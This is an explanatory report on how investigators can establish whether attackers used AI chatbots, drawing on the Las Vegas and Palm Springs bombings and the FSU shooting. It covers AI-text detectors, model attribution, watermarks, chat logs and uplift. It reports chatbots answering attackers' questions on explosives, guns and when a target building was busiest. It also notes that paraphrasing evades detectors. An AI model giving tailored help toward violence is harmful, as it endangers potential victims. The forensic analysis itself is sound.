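The simplest detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the tokens before it. They average the scores and flag any passage above a threshold, because AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human text. Binoculars, a well-known research detector, compares the predictions of two models. Commercial products such as Pangram are trained on large collections of human and AI text to distinguish between them.

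The best systems are now very good at detecting AI writing in long, unedited passages. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose AI models whether a person or an AI had written each of 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English documents written by people. Pangram 4.1 also identified 97% and wrongly flagged none. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind. Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram had classed as human, though some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written.

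Police could not have got such results from a chatbot at the time of the Las Vegas attack. In the same study, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged the authorship of the prose correctly 55% of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time. It would have done little better than chance on one of Livelsberger's letters. Specialised detectors were a better choice then.

Length is a bigger obstacle than the year. The documents in the study by Desai and colleagues averaged 751 words, while many of a chatbot's factual answers are only a sentence or two long. A detector averages over tokens, and an average of ten numbers varies more than an average of two hundred, so more short human passages cross the threshold by chance.

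Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out how much more. Suppose an analyst sets the threshold on human passages of length n₀, and the average human score is the same at every length. For passages of length n, the rate of false flags is then

1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

where z is how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the human average at length n₀, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that falls below x. For a 1% rate of false flags, z is about 2.33. If the passages are a quarter as long, the square root is one half, so the threshold is only about 1.16 standard deviations above the average and 12% of human passages cross it.

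They found the same problem in tests on real text. They set Binoculars to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. With the same threshold, it flagged 29% of human passages at 10 tokens. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought false flags back to about 5%, but Binoculars then detected only 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens and 11% at 10 tokens.

The one published fragment of the Palm Springs chatbot's answers, "could theoretically yield meaningful insights", is five words long. At about that length, the detector Binoculars flags AI text only about twice as often as human text, so its result would be very weak evidence, even though many people would say the fragment sounds like a chatbot.

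Janga and Zhan's figures are probably pessimistic because they tested older methods that rely on small models, and newer detectors may do better. *SnapJudge* (2026), on mathematical and scientific writing, reports catching more than 80% of AI-written proofs and 88% of prose passages under 100 words, with thresholds set to flag only 0.1% of human text. But even a short proof involves many choices of wording, whereas most correct answers to a question such as whether fireworks are legal in a certain state will be nearly the same whoever writes them.

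Editing also makes detectors less reliable. The detectors that *SnapJudge* compares caught between about 1% and 13% of human texts that an AI had lightly polished. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), a detector ranked an AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a human draft about 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This fell to 78% after an AI had heavily edited the human drafts. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), detectors set to flag 1% of human documents flagged between 0% and 20% of them after paraphrasing.

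Part of the problem is that "AI-written" has more than one definition. Desai and colleagues note that their test data counts any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even when the model changed about 2% of the words. Pangram reserves its label for heavier editing. A detective who receives a flag on a suspect's letter would need to know which definition applies, because having a chatbot fix the spelling is very different from having it write the letter.

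### What a flag is worth

The chance that a flagged document is AI-written also depends on how common AI writing is among the documents tested. The following numbers are illustrative and come from neither case.

Suppose investigators seize 10,000 documents, of which 1 in 100 is AI-written. Their detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 AI-written documents, and 99 of the 9,900 others. Of the 189 flagged documents, 90 are AI-written:

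0.90 × 0.01 ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 48%

So a flag from a detector that sounds nearly infallible is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If half the documents were AI-written, about 99% of the same detector's flags would be right.

The error rates matter just as much. Based on the results for Gemini 4 Carbon, the detector would flag 97 of the AI-written documents and about one of the others, so nearly every flag would be correct. Binoculars, at 200 tokens and a 5% rate of false flags, would produce 59 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so a flagged document would have about an 11% chance of being AI-written.

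An analyst seldom knows what share of a suspect's papers is AI-written, so it is safer to report the first result as a ratio, saying that the detector is 90 times as likely to flag a document if an AI wrote it than if a person did. A judge or jury can then weigh that with everything else they know about the document. The ratio is only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate it, which should come from texts of similar length and kind. Janga and Zhan found that one detector, using a single threshold for 50-token passages, wrongly flagged 13% of human-written passages from Wikipedia but under 1% of those from news stories. Nobody seems to have published such rates for bombers' manifestos.

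Even if a detector had correctly flagged one of Livelsberger's letters, the result would have shown only that a chatbot probably drafted or polished it. Police would still have needed his phone or OpenAI's records to learn who had used the chatbot, when, and what he had asked about explosives.

### Naming the model

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) listed attributing text to a particular AI system or user as an unsolved problem. Researchers have since made a lot of progress on identifying the system but hardly any on identifying the user, who may not be identifiable from the text alone.

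One approach is to model each company's writing style separately. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, adapted a language model to the output of each of five model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. Their system checks which adapted version best predicts each token of a new text, and limits each token's influence so that a few odd words can't decide the result. It identified the right family 99.7% of the time on familiar subjects and model versions. Accuracy fell to 84% with new versions, and to 74% when the subject was also new. Investigators would often face both changes, because companies keep updating their models and few researchers train such systems on criminals' notes.

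Desai and colleagues asked general-purpose models to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces without giving them a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of texts from eight other companies. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model in this test, was right for 35% of the texts from those eight.

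Some of the mistakes are systematic. The three strongest models in the test attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. One possible reason is distillation, in which a model trained on another's output picks up its style. An investigator who relied on style could send a legal demand to Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, instead of to Moonshot.

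Naming the exact model is much harder. Fable 5.2 named the right one for 11% of texts overall, and for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. For three models released before mid-2025, the figure was 64%, apparently because newer models have had more time to learn the older models' style. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) had already found that errors were concentrated among models of the same family.

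An expert judging what ChatGPT told Livelsberger in the Las Vegas case would want the exact version he used, which OpenAI may have in its records. A stylistic comparison would more likely have identified only the company, OpenAI, which police already knew.

### Watermarks

A language model chooses each token from a list of candidates, each with its own probability. A watermark influences these choices using a secret key. In a simple version, the key determines which half of the candidates are favoured at each step, and the model is slightly more likely to choose them. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the favoured tokens.

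Text without the watermark should contain about half favoured tokens. If 65 out of 100 are favoured, chance alone would produce so many less than once in 500 tries, which is decent evidence of a watermark. The same proportion in a short answer, 13 out of 20, would come up by chance about once in 8 tries. (This is arithmetic for the simple version, not a measurement of a commercial system.)

Google's system, SynthID, also adjusts the probabilities of tokens. It can work on as few as three sentences, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open sources AI text watermarking for Gemini*, and becomes more accurate on longer text. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the watermark survives cropping and mild paraphrasing, but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence score. SynthID is also less effective on answers to factual questions.

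Factual text is hard to watermark because the model often has little choice of words. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) gives an example from programming, where "import numpy as" is almost always followed by "np". *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) notes that a model asked for Shakespeare's most famous saying should answer "To be, or not to be", and a watermark could only make that answer worse.

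Factual answers may still carry some watermark. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) found that models are often unsure about numbers, identifiers and dates, which leaves room for a watermark to change them. Such changes would make the mark easier to detect but could also make the answer wrong. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company's method has no practical effect on the quality or content of Claude's answers.

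Watermarks mostly came too late to help investigators in the two bombings. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises marking for models launched in the European Union from 2 August 2026. OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026, in an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), that it was extending its marking to text in the EU. So the answers Livelsberger received in December 2024 probably had no watermark. Google had introduced text watermarks earlier, and nobody has named the application Bartkus used, so its replies could conceivably have had one. But investigators would have needed a passage in its original wording to detect a watermark, and if they had that from the chat record, they didn't need the watermark.

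The companies are responding to the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required providers to make AI-generated text detectable. The Act exempts "very short text", according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, and many answers to simple factual questions might qualify. A voluntary code, described in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, calls for marking that is reliable "as far as technically feasible". Information Age expects both OpenAI and Anthropic to apply their watermarks worldwide, though OpenAI's update mentions only the EU.

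Police would also need a way to read the watermark. In August 2026, OpenAI's public checking tool accepted images, audio files and PDFs, but its description did not list plain text. An investigator with a typed note might have needed the company's help. A note without a watermark could still be AI-written, because an older model might have produced it or someone might have rewritten the model's answer.

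### Copied errors and other procedural fingerprints

Teachers sometimes detect copying from shared mistakes. Two pupils who both reach the right answer may have worked separately, but if both make the same strange error, one probably copied from the other or both used the same source. Similarly, if two sets of instructions for building something share correct steps, that is weak evidence of copying because the task itself may require them. A shared unnecessary step or peculiar mistake is stronger evidence.

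To use an error as evidence that a suspect consulted a chatbot, investigators would have to find the error in his notes or work it out from what he built. They would also have to show that the chatbot makes the same error when asked a similar question, and that the suspect could not easily have picked it up elsewhere. Ruling out other sources may be the hardest part, because chatbots learn from public text and the error may have come from an old web page that the suspect could have read himself. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the error, since the chatbot may make a different mistake the next time or the provider may have withdrawn the version he used.

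No published study appears to have tested this way of tracing technical protocols to AI output, so its error rate is unknown. One likely reason is that a realistic test would require researchers to collect dangerous instructions from chatbots and share them with other researchers.

The closest evidence comes from less dangerous kinds of writing. Desai and colleagues found that the models they tested recognise Gemini's news articles partly by their invented sources and quotes, and by the common default names it gives to invented people. By analogy, instructions that cite a nonexistent manual might suggest that a chatbot wrote them. People also misremember titles, so such a citation would be little more than a reason to look further.

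Computer code is another partial comparison, because a program is also a set of instructions. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test for recognising AI-written code, has detectors identify the model family because naming individual models is becoming impractical. A seized program contains the exact text that the model or programmer wrote, but debris from an explosion may show what someone made without preserving the wording of the instructions he followed.

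In Palm Springs, the recipe Park allegedly had resembled one from 1995, long before anyone could have got it from a chatbot. The resemblance gives no reason to suspect AI, though a chatbot might provide the same recipe. In Las Vegas, officials have not described any mistake in the device that matched something ChatGPT wrote. Outsiders can't look for one either, since police never published ChatGPT's answers.

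### What fingerprints could still do

A fingerprint could be useful when police find a long document but no phone. If the document were a few pages of printed instructions, a detector could establish that an AI probably wrote it, and a stylistic comparison could suggest which company's AI. Such comparisons succeed about 98% of the time for the three largest companies, so they are a reasonable way to decide who should get the first preservation request. A wrong guess does little harm, since the request only makes a company keep its data. Some other companies' models write like Claude or ChatGPT, so a careful investigator would send requests to several companies.

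Fingerprints might also help link documents. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) presents Anubis, a tool that tests whether most samples in a set of code came from a particular model. If a similar tool worked for prose, police could check whether most of a set of unsigned threats came from one model. A positive result would be weak evidence of a single sender, because many people use the same few chatbots, but it might be worth following up if the threats also shared an unusual detail.

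Style can sometimes also lead investigators to a person, if he wrote the text himself, and they used it this way long before chatbots. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes many cases where language evidence linked a suspect to a disputed text or helped rule him out, and *Every Step Counts* (2025) mentions applications in counterterrorism.

AI models have made some authors much easier to identify from their writing. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 named the username behind 31% of recent comments on the discussion site Reddit, and behind 69% of those by very active users. When it gave an author's name with at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. But the method depends on the model having seen the person's writing before. Opus 5.5 identified none of the Reddit accounts that had not previously been active in the forum.

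The models' verdicts also come with explanations that investigators can check, but these can mislead. Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date older than modern chatbots as proof that a human wrote the text, although anyone can type an old date. When it used this argument on human drafts that an AI had rewritten, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) recommends that investigators with full access to an AI system treat watermark inspection and similar techniques as "forensic indicators rather than automatic proof of causality". The advice applies even more to detectives who have only a piece of paper, though they may be able to use it to get better evidence. In the Maine case, OpenAI could evidently find an account from the text of a prompt, so a provider that still has the conversation might be able to find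 the account from a long passage of its chatbot's answer. Investigators would then need the fingerprint only to choose which company to ask.

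## What the records show about whether the chatbot helped

Investigators can prove from a provider's log that a suspect asked about explosives, but to learn whether the answers helped him, they have to compare the log with what he did afterwards and with what he could have known without the chatbot. The public evidence from the two bombings allows only part of that comparison, mainly because almost none of the chatbots' answers have been published.

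### Comparing each question with what followed

For each exchange in a log, an investigator can record the question, the chatbot's answer, what the suspect did next, when each happened, and where else he could have found the information. If he did what he had asked about, that suggests he asked in earnest. If what he did also matches a detail that first came from the chatbot, he probably relied on the answer. If he had no other easy source for that detail, there is an argument that the chatbot made him more capable (uplift).

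To judge whether the chatbot helped, investigators need to know who mentioned each detail first, so they need the whole conversation in its original order. A man who asks about the legal limit on a product by its brand name has already heard of it. But if the name first appears in one of the chatbot's replies and he buys the product the next day, the chatbot may well have given him the idea.

The Florida State University shooting of April 2025 is a useful comparison because a journalist has since obtained the chat logs, including the answers. According to Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026), the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, spent nearly three hours that morning asking ChatGPT about firearms and mass shootings, and it answered in detail each time. He asked when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT gave a window around lunchtime on weekdays, and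 the shooting began there within that window, on a Thursday. (Ikner has pleaded not guilty.)

The match in timing is good evidence that Ikner relied on the chatbot, much better than a list of questions would be. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot helped him, since a student could probably have guessed that the union fills up at lunchtime. He asked his last question, about how to operate his shotgun, about three minutes before the attack. The shotgun then failed, so even a question asked minutes before an act doesn't show that the answer worked.

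The table makes the same comparison for the two bombings.

| Questions | Published answers | What the attacker did | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, 27 December: legal limits on purchases | None | Bought explosive material on 28 December | Published laws, shops |
| Las Vegas, 27 December: where to buy guns, fireworks and explosives | None | Bought guns on 27 December and explosive material the next day | Web searches, shops |
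| Las Vegas, 27 December: properties of explosives and firearms | None | Shot himself seconds before the explosion | Army experience, web searches |
| Las Vegas, 27 December: phones that need no personal details | None | No matching purchase reported | Web searches, shops |
| Palm Springs, about 22 January: making a powerful explosion | Part of one reply, undated | Allegedly ran experiments with Park from late January; bombed the clinic on 17 May | His own experience, Park |

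### What matches in Las Vegas

The best match is between Livelsberger's questions about an explosive product and his purchase the next day. The product was a type of rifle target that explodes when shot. (When the Associated Press story in Carrier Management (2025) says that he looked for information on "explosive targets", it means this product, not places to attack.)

Livelsberger named a brand in one of the published questions. According to KTNV, Assistant Sheriff Koren said financial records and the journal confirmed that Livelsberger bought what he believed was that brand, but it was a different product of the same type. The police laboratory found ingredients consistent with the product he bought. An investigator who relied on the chat log alone would have named the wrong product.

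The brand name also suggests that Livelsberger knew what he wanted before he asked that question, but the published questions don't show whether ChatGPT had mentioned the brand earlier in the conversation.

The match with the gun purchases is harder to interpret because he bought the guns on the day he asked the questions. The editors' note in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 886* says the released logs show him using ChatGPT throughout the morning and early afternoon. Tom's Hardware reported that he sent his prompts within an hour. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Tom's Hardware was describing only some of the prompts. Without the time of the gun purchase, neither account shows whether he asked before he bought the guns.

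The questions described in the press don't cover some important parts of the attack. Livelsberger bought what police believe was fuel on 29 December. He also loaded the truck with material that an ATF official called "an attempt to weaponize the device". His journal for 31 December describes a plan to attack the glass walkway at the Grand Canyon, and investigators did not know why he changed his mind. He may have asked ChatGPT about some of this in prompts that police didn't release, but the published evidence doesn't show that the chatbot played a part in his choice of target.

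### What set off the explosion

Some of Livelsberger's questions to ChatGPT were about how gunfire affects explosives, and he shot himself seconds before the explosion. These two facts don't establish that he asked whether a method would work, learned that it would, and then used it, though they may suggest it.

The physical evidence doesn't establish whether the chatbot helped. Kenny Cooper of the ATF said on 7 January 2025 that the initial flame could have come from several sources, including the gunshot and an electrical fault in the truck, and that investigators could not yet confirm or eliminate any of them. A frame-by-frame analysis of the video showed that the fuel caught fire first.

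The coroner's report, released in June 2025, says that Livelsberger shot himself seconds before the explosion, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. That timing doesn't establish that the gunshot set off the device, and the newspaper's account of the police review in November doesn't identify an ignition source. The chat log can't establish the cause either, because it shows only what Livelsberger was considering beforehand.

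Even if the ATF had confirmed that the gunshot was the cause, investigators would still need ChatGPT's answer to show reliance.

The explosion was also weaker than it could have been, given what was in the truck. Cooper said it wasn't clear whether Livelsberger had backed away from setting off the more powerful materials or had tried and failed. The weak explosion therefore doesn't show how good ChatGPT's answers were, because he may have backed away, received poor advice, not followed good advice, or received no advice on the point. It also provides no evidence that ChatGPT made the attack more damaging, though ChatGPT may still have made the preparations easier.

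### What Bartkus and Park already had

In Palm Springs, prosecutors described a conversation about a chemical that Park was supplying. Ding and colleagues report that, according to the complaint, analysis of the blast site showed only that the chemical could have been part of the explosive mixture, and its use could not be "conclusively established". The Los Angeles Times reported in June 2025 that officials were also awaiting an analysis of the chemicals Park had shipped. The Blaze, however, describes the materials Park allegedly provided as "ultimately used in the attack".

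The prosecutors' account is still plausible. Bartkus had received large amounts of the chemical, including a shipment that Park paid for days before the bombing, and a large explosion can leave little to analyse. But the laboratory result doesn't confirm that Bartkus detonated what he had asked about, so investigators can't treat his question as a description of the bomb.

Ding and colleagues and The Blaze, citing the complaint, date Park's online purchases of the chemical from October 2022 to May 2025. The first was about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public and more than two years before Bartkus's reported chatbot conversation in January 2025, so that conversation can't explain why Park started buying the chemical. However, he may have had another purpose for it in 2022, and the chatbot could still have influenced what Bartkus did with it in 2025.

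Agents also found written recipes for explosives. They were at Bartkus's home according to The New York Times, but at Park's according to the complaint, as quoted by The Blaze.

The recipes are evidence that the two men had a source other than the chatbot, but investigators found them in a search after the bombing. Unless the notes are dated, they don't show that Park had the recipes in January or shared them with Bartkus during his visit. Park could also have copied some of them from a chatbot. An investigator would want to know when he wrote them and whether they contain anything from Bartkus's conversation.

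Anonymous law enforcement sources told the Los Angeles Times that Bartkus was skilled with explosive devices, though the newspaper doesn't say how they knew. If they were right, he is less likely to have needed a chatbot for the basics.

Experience doesn't rule out uplift, though. A skilled person can ask more precise questions, recognise a bad answer and make use of a partial one that might be useless to a beginner. The published fragment of the chatbot's reply concerns a line of testing that Bartkus had evidently proposed himself. If the reply came from the conversation of about 22 January, the garage experiments began within days of it, which would be the most suggestive sign of reliance in either bombing.

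A man who had built rockets for years might well test explosives without a chatbot's encouragement, especially with a like-minded visitor in the house. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1104*, records show that the chatbot responded to questions about an explosive's composition, but the entry doesn't reproduce the responses. To tell whether the chatbot made a difference, investigators would need notes, messages or purchases from before and after the conversation. The chatbot probably contributed if the two men changed their method immediately after an answer recommended the change, and probably didn't contribute much if they carried on as before.

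The public evidence suggests that the project already had a supplier and an experienced builder when Bartkus turned to the chatbot. The chatbot may have encouraged him or solved a particular problem for him, but it almost certainly did not provide the whole plan.

### "Game-changer" or public information?

Carrier Management reported that Sheriff McMahill called the use of generative AI a "game-changer". In a longer quotation in TRT World, which sounds more general, McMahill says people knew AI would "change the game at some point or another in, really, all of our lives". He then says ChatGPT helped Livelsberger build a device and "learn information all across the country". He also called the moment "concerning" and "instructive" for other police forces.

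McMahill may also have used the shorter phrase, but saying that AI is changing everyone's lives does not establish that it changed the outcome of this attack. His claim that ChatGPT helped build the device is more specific, and police have published no ChatGPT answer that would support it.

OpenAI countered that the information was already public and came with warnings. The company had a strong interest in playing down the chatbot's role, but its description is probably accurate, though it may be incomplete, because a person could research most of the published questions on ordinary websites.

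Even when information is public, a chatbot can save a user from reading several pages, pick out the relevant facts from irrelevant or contradictory material, and tailor the answer to the user's circumstances. Livelsberger asked about supplies along his route and about rules in more than one state, so a good answer would have combined facts from several places. In Florida, ChatGPT tailored its answer to one building on one campus.

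Saving an hour by using a chatbot makes little difference to a man who has a week to prepare and has already decided to act. It might matter more to someone who would otherwise have lost interest, made a mistake or asked a friend who then called the police. Livelsberger seems closer to the first case, since he was buying guns on the same day and had years of military training. A warning wouldn't have made the answer it came with less useful, unless it had persuaded him to stop.

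Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, suggested that a sophisticated chatbot could also give violent people "strategically valuable, illustrative scenarios", according to SFist. That concern is plausible for chatbots in general, but in the published Las Vegas questions, the attacker asked for facts, not scenarios. Experts whom the Las Vegas Review-Journal consulted in January 2025 disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role in the attack should raise safety concerns.

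Livelsberger's ordinary internet searches could help narrow the disagreement. The police laboratory extracted them from his phone, The Black Vault reported. If he had already found the same facts through a search engine, ChatGPT added little, but the case that it helped him would be much stronger if he had searched without success and then got a usable answer from it. None of the coverage describes anyone comparing these searches with his ChatGPT queries.

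OpenAI made a similar argument about the Florida shooting, saying that ChatGPT had "provided factual responses" available from public sources and had not encouraged harm. The state attorney general's office disputed this after reviewing the logs, according to Straight Arrow News' *Florida suspects ChatGPT had a hand in the deadly FSU shooting*. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 into whether the chatbot had aided or abetted the crime, Fortune (2026) reported. That question differs from uplift because criminal law generally allows a person to be guilty of aiding a crime that would have happened anyway. However, it usually requires an intention to help, which is hard to apply to software.

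### But-for causation

Lawyers call one event a "but-for" cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. The AI Incident Database uses a version of this test. It counts a case as an incident only if an AI system played an important role in the chain of events and the specific harm would not have occurred without it.

The database's editors doubted that Las Vegas met the test. They wrote in a note that ChatGPT's role "appears to be secondary", but they included the case because it was one of the first prominent attacks linked to generative AI. The Palm Springs entry refers to the same note. The inclusion of the two bombings therefore doesn't mean the editors found that AI caused either one.

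A researcher who used only the database's categories could miss this. Each entry's machine-generated classification lists "AI" as the main cause of the risk and "unintentional" as the intent. Those labels are misleading for two deliberate bombings, and anyone who used them to count AI-caused attacks would get the wrong total.

But-for causation is also stricter than uplift. If ChatGPT saved Livelsberger an afternoon of research, it made his attack slightly easier, but he would probably have carried it out anyway. The test can give odd results when information was available from several sources. If Bartkus could have got the information from either the chatbot or Park, neither was a but-for cause of his knowing it, even if he learned it from the chatbot.

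The result also depends on how precisely one describes the harm. Without ChatGPT, Livelsberger might have bought different materials or started his journey a day later. In that case, the exact explosion of 1 January would not have happened, but a very similar one might have. An investigator who says that a chatbot "caused" an attack should specify whether, without the chatbot, there would have been no such attack or only a slightly different one.

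### Asking the chatbot the same questions again

If the original answers are missing, investigators can put the questions to the chatbot again. Ideally, they use the same model version and settings, enter the whole conversation in its original order, and repeat the test many times, counting how often the chatbot answers, refuses or adds a warning. They can also compare its answers with what an ordinary web search would have found at the time.

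Repetition matters because a chatbot's answers vary. In April 2026 a reporter opened two ChatGPT accounts minutes apart and found one much more cautious than the other, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT gave me chilling advice* (2026). Suppose a chatbot refuses a question in all n runs of a test. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest rate at which it might still answer is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

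A single refusal is almost no evidence that the chatbot would keep refusing a question, because it could still answer up to 95% of the time. After 20 refusals in a row, it could still answer up to 14% of the time, and after 300, up to about 1%. The Las Vegas newspaper reporter who got a refusal on one of Livelsberger's questions in January 2025 may have asked it only once.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and the system is unchanged. But providers retire old models and can change a chatbot's instructions and safety filters without changing its name. The newspaper's test took place within weeks of the original conversation, but a test on a current version of ChatGPT would mostly show how OpenAI's safeguards work now. Only the provider could rerun the questions on the original system, if it had kept a copy.

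Missing context is just as serious a problem. Mother Jones found that Ikner sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages in the year before the Florida shooting. Court filings put more than 200 AI messages into evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). A tester who had only the messages in evidence could not recreate the history that ChatGPT might have drawn on.

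In the Palm Springs case, outsiders can't run the test at all, because prosecutors published neither the questions nor the name of the application.

Even a perfect test would show only how the chatbot tends to answer, not what Livelsberger read on 27 December. Investigators who already have the answers an attacker received can still use a test to check whether those answers were typical. A test can also support a limited claim about how much the chatbot helped. If its answers are no better than the first page of search results, it probably didn't give the attacker much that he couldn't have found quickly himself.

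### Wording for official reports

"Used AI to help plan the attack", the finding of the Las Vegas police review, suggests reliance without stating it. The Department of Justice chose a better verb when it wrote that Bartkus "researched" explosions, since the chat records can support that by themselves. A report could go further and deal with use, reliance and uplift in separate sentences. For Las Vegas, it might read:

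Records show that Livelsberger asked ChatGPT about explosives, firearms, purchases and phones on 27 December 2024. He bought guns that day and explosive material the next. Investigators have not published ChatGPT's answers, shown that he acted on them, or published an assessment of whether they made the attack easier or more damaging.

For Palm Springs:

According to an FBI affidavit, on about 22 January 2025 Bartkus asked an AI chat application about making powerful explosions. He and Park allegedly ran experiments in the following weeks. The published evidence does not show whether the two men used the application's answers in those experiments, or whether the answers added to what they already knew.

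If investigators find that a suspect relied on a chatbot, they should identify the chatbot's answer and the act that followed it, and say whether the suspect had already planned that act. If they assess uplift, they should state what they compared the chatbot with, such as a web search, a manual or an accomplice.

"No evidence of uplift" could mean that investigators compared the chatbot's answers with other sources and found no advantage, or that nobody made the comparison. No public account of either bombing describes such a comparison.

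## Investigations in which the suspect or the records are missing

In both Las Vegas and Palm Springs, investigators had the bomber's name within a day or so and could read at least part of a phone he had left at the scene. They could then use his identity to find his devices and accounts.

Other cases may be harder to investigate because the provider has deleted the conversation or is in a country where an American warrant has no force. If the attacker ran an AI model on his own computer, no provider has a record. Not knowing who the attacker is would probably be the worst problem, because an ordinary request to a provider has to identify an account.

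### How long providers keep conversations

A conversation's survival depends mostly on whether the user deleted it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary chats stay in the account until the user deletes them. OpenAI then removes them from view immediately and schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day period for Claude. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), saved conversations expire after 18 months by default, though users can change that period.

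| Chatbot | Conversation the user keeps | Conversation the user deletes | What may last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Chats OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons (no period given) |
| Claude | No fixed limit given | Up to 30 days | Flagged chats, up to 2 years; safety scores, up to 7 years |
| Gemini | 18 months by default | No period given in the notice | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |

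Under the exceptions in the last column, if Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation as breaking its rules, the company may keep the text for two years and the systems' score for seven. The company could therefore keep a deleted conversation about explosives longer than a harmless one. After the text is gone, police might still learn from the score that an account once raised concern, but not what the user wrote.

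Google's exception has the opposite weakness because Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. The text of a chat may therefore survive for three years without a name attached.

OpenAI also stores some files separately from the conversation that produced them. Deleting the chat doesn't delete a saved file, so investigators who request only conversations could miss the only remaining record.

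### What a 30-day limit would have meant

If Livelsberger had deleted his conversation on 27 December 2024, the day he asked the questions, OpenAI could have kept a copy for up to 30 days, until 26 January. Police had his name by 2 January, so they would have had at most 24 days to get a preservation request to the company, and fewer if it had erased the copy sooner.

Bartkus's research dated from about 22 January 2025, some 115 days before the bombing. If he had deleted the conversation on 22 January, a provider that keeps deleted conversations for 30 days would have erased it by 21 February, 85 days before police knew there was a crime. A request on the day of the bombing could have recovered a deleted conversation only if he had deleted it after about 17 April.

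No official has said that either man deleted anything. If neither did, the standard terms in the table would have preserved both men's conversations. But Google keeps some chats out of the user's history and holds them for only 72 hours. A record kept that briefly would have disappeared before either attack.

If a small developer built the unnamed Palm Springs application on a larger company's model, the larger company may have kept very little. OpenAI, for example, deletes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them, and it has agreed with some customers never to store them. By May 2025, the developer might have been the only company with a copy.

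Anthropic has since narrowed this gap for its most capable models, the Mythos class, by keeping data from them for 30 days even when a business customer had previously arranged for it to keep none. Thirty days would have covered the five days in Las Vegas but not the 115 in Palm Springs.

### The order to keep deleted conversations

For four and a half months in 2025, OpenAI had to keep most of what its users deleted. On 13 May, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve output logs "that would otherwise be deleted" because The New York Times was suing it for copyright infringement. Three days later, Wang (2025) denied OpenAI's motion to reconsider in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

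OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving data from accounts linked to websites that the news publishers had named.

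OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes the remaining data as limited user data from April to September 2025. Only a small legal and security team can access it, and only to meet legal obligations. The order never covered ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers, or businesses whose data OpenAI doesn't store.

Wang made the order on 13 May, four days before the Palm Springs bombing. If Bartkus used ChatGPT and deleted the conversation after mid-April, the copy would probably still have existed, and the order would have preserved it. If Livelsberger deleted a conversation in December, the copy would have been gone months before the order.

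It is less clear whether a detective could obtain this stored data. A criminal warrant creates a legal obligation, but OpenAI has said that it will not hand the data to "anyone else at this time", and no public case appears to have tested whether a warrant would override that position. The copyright case has shown that courts can make the company hand over old conversations. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

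For users outside the exceptions, ordinary deletion has resumed. Investigators can't count on a copyright dispute to preserve evidence of the next attack.

### Providers abroad, and models with no provider

Police can sometimes get records from foreign providers without much difficulty. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, Canadian police sought records from several online platforms. Every company that had received a request had complied by late September, a police spokesman said in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. Companies with offices, customers and reputations in a country have reasons to cooperate with its police.

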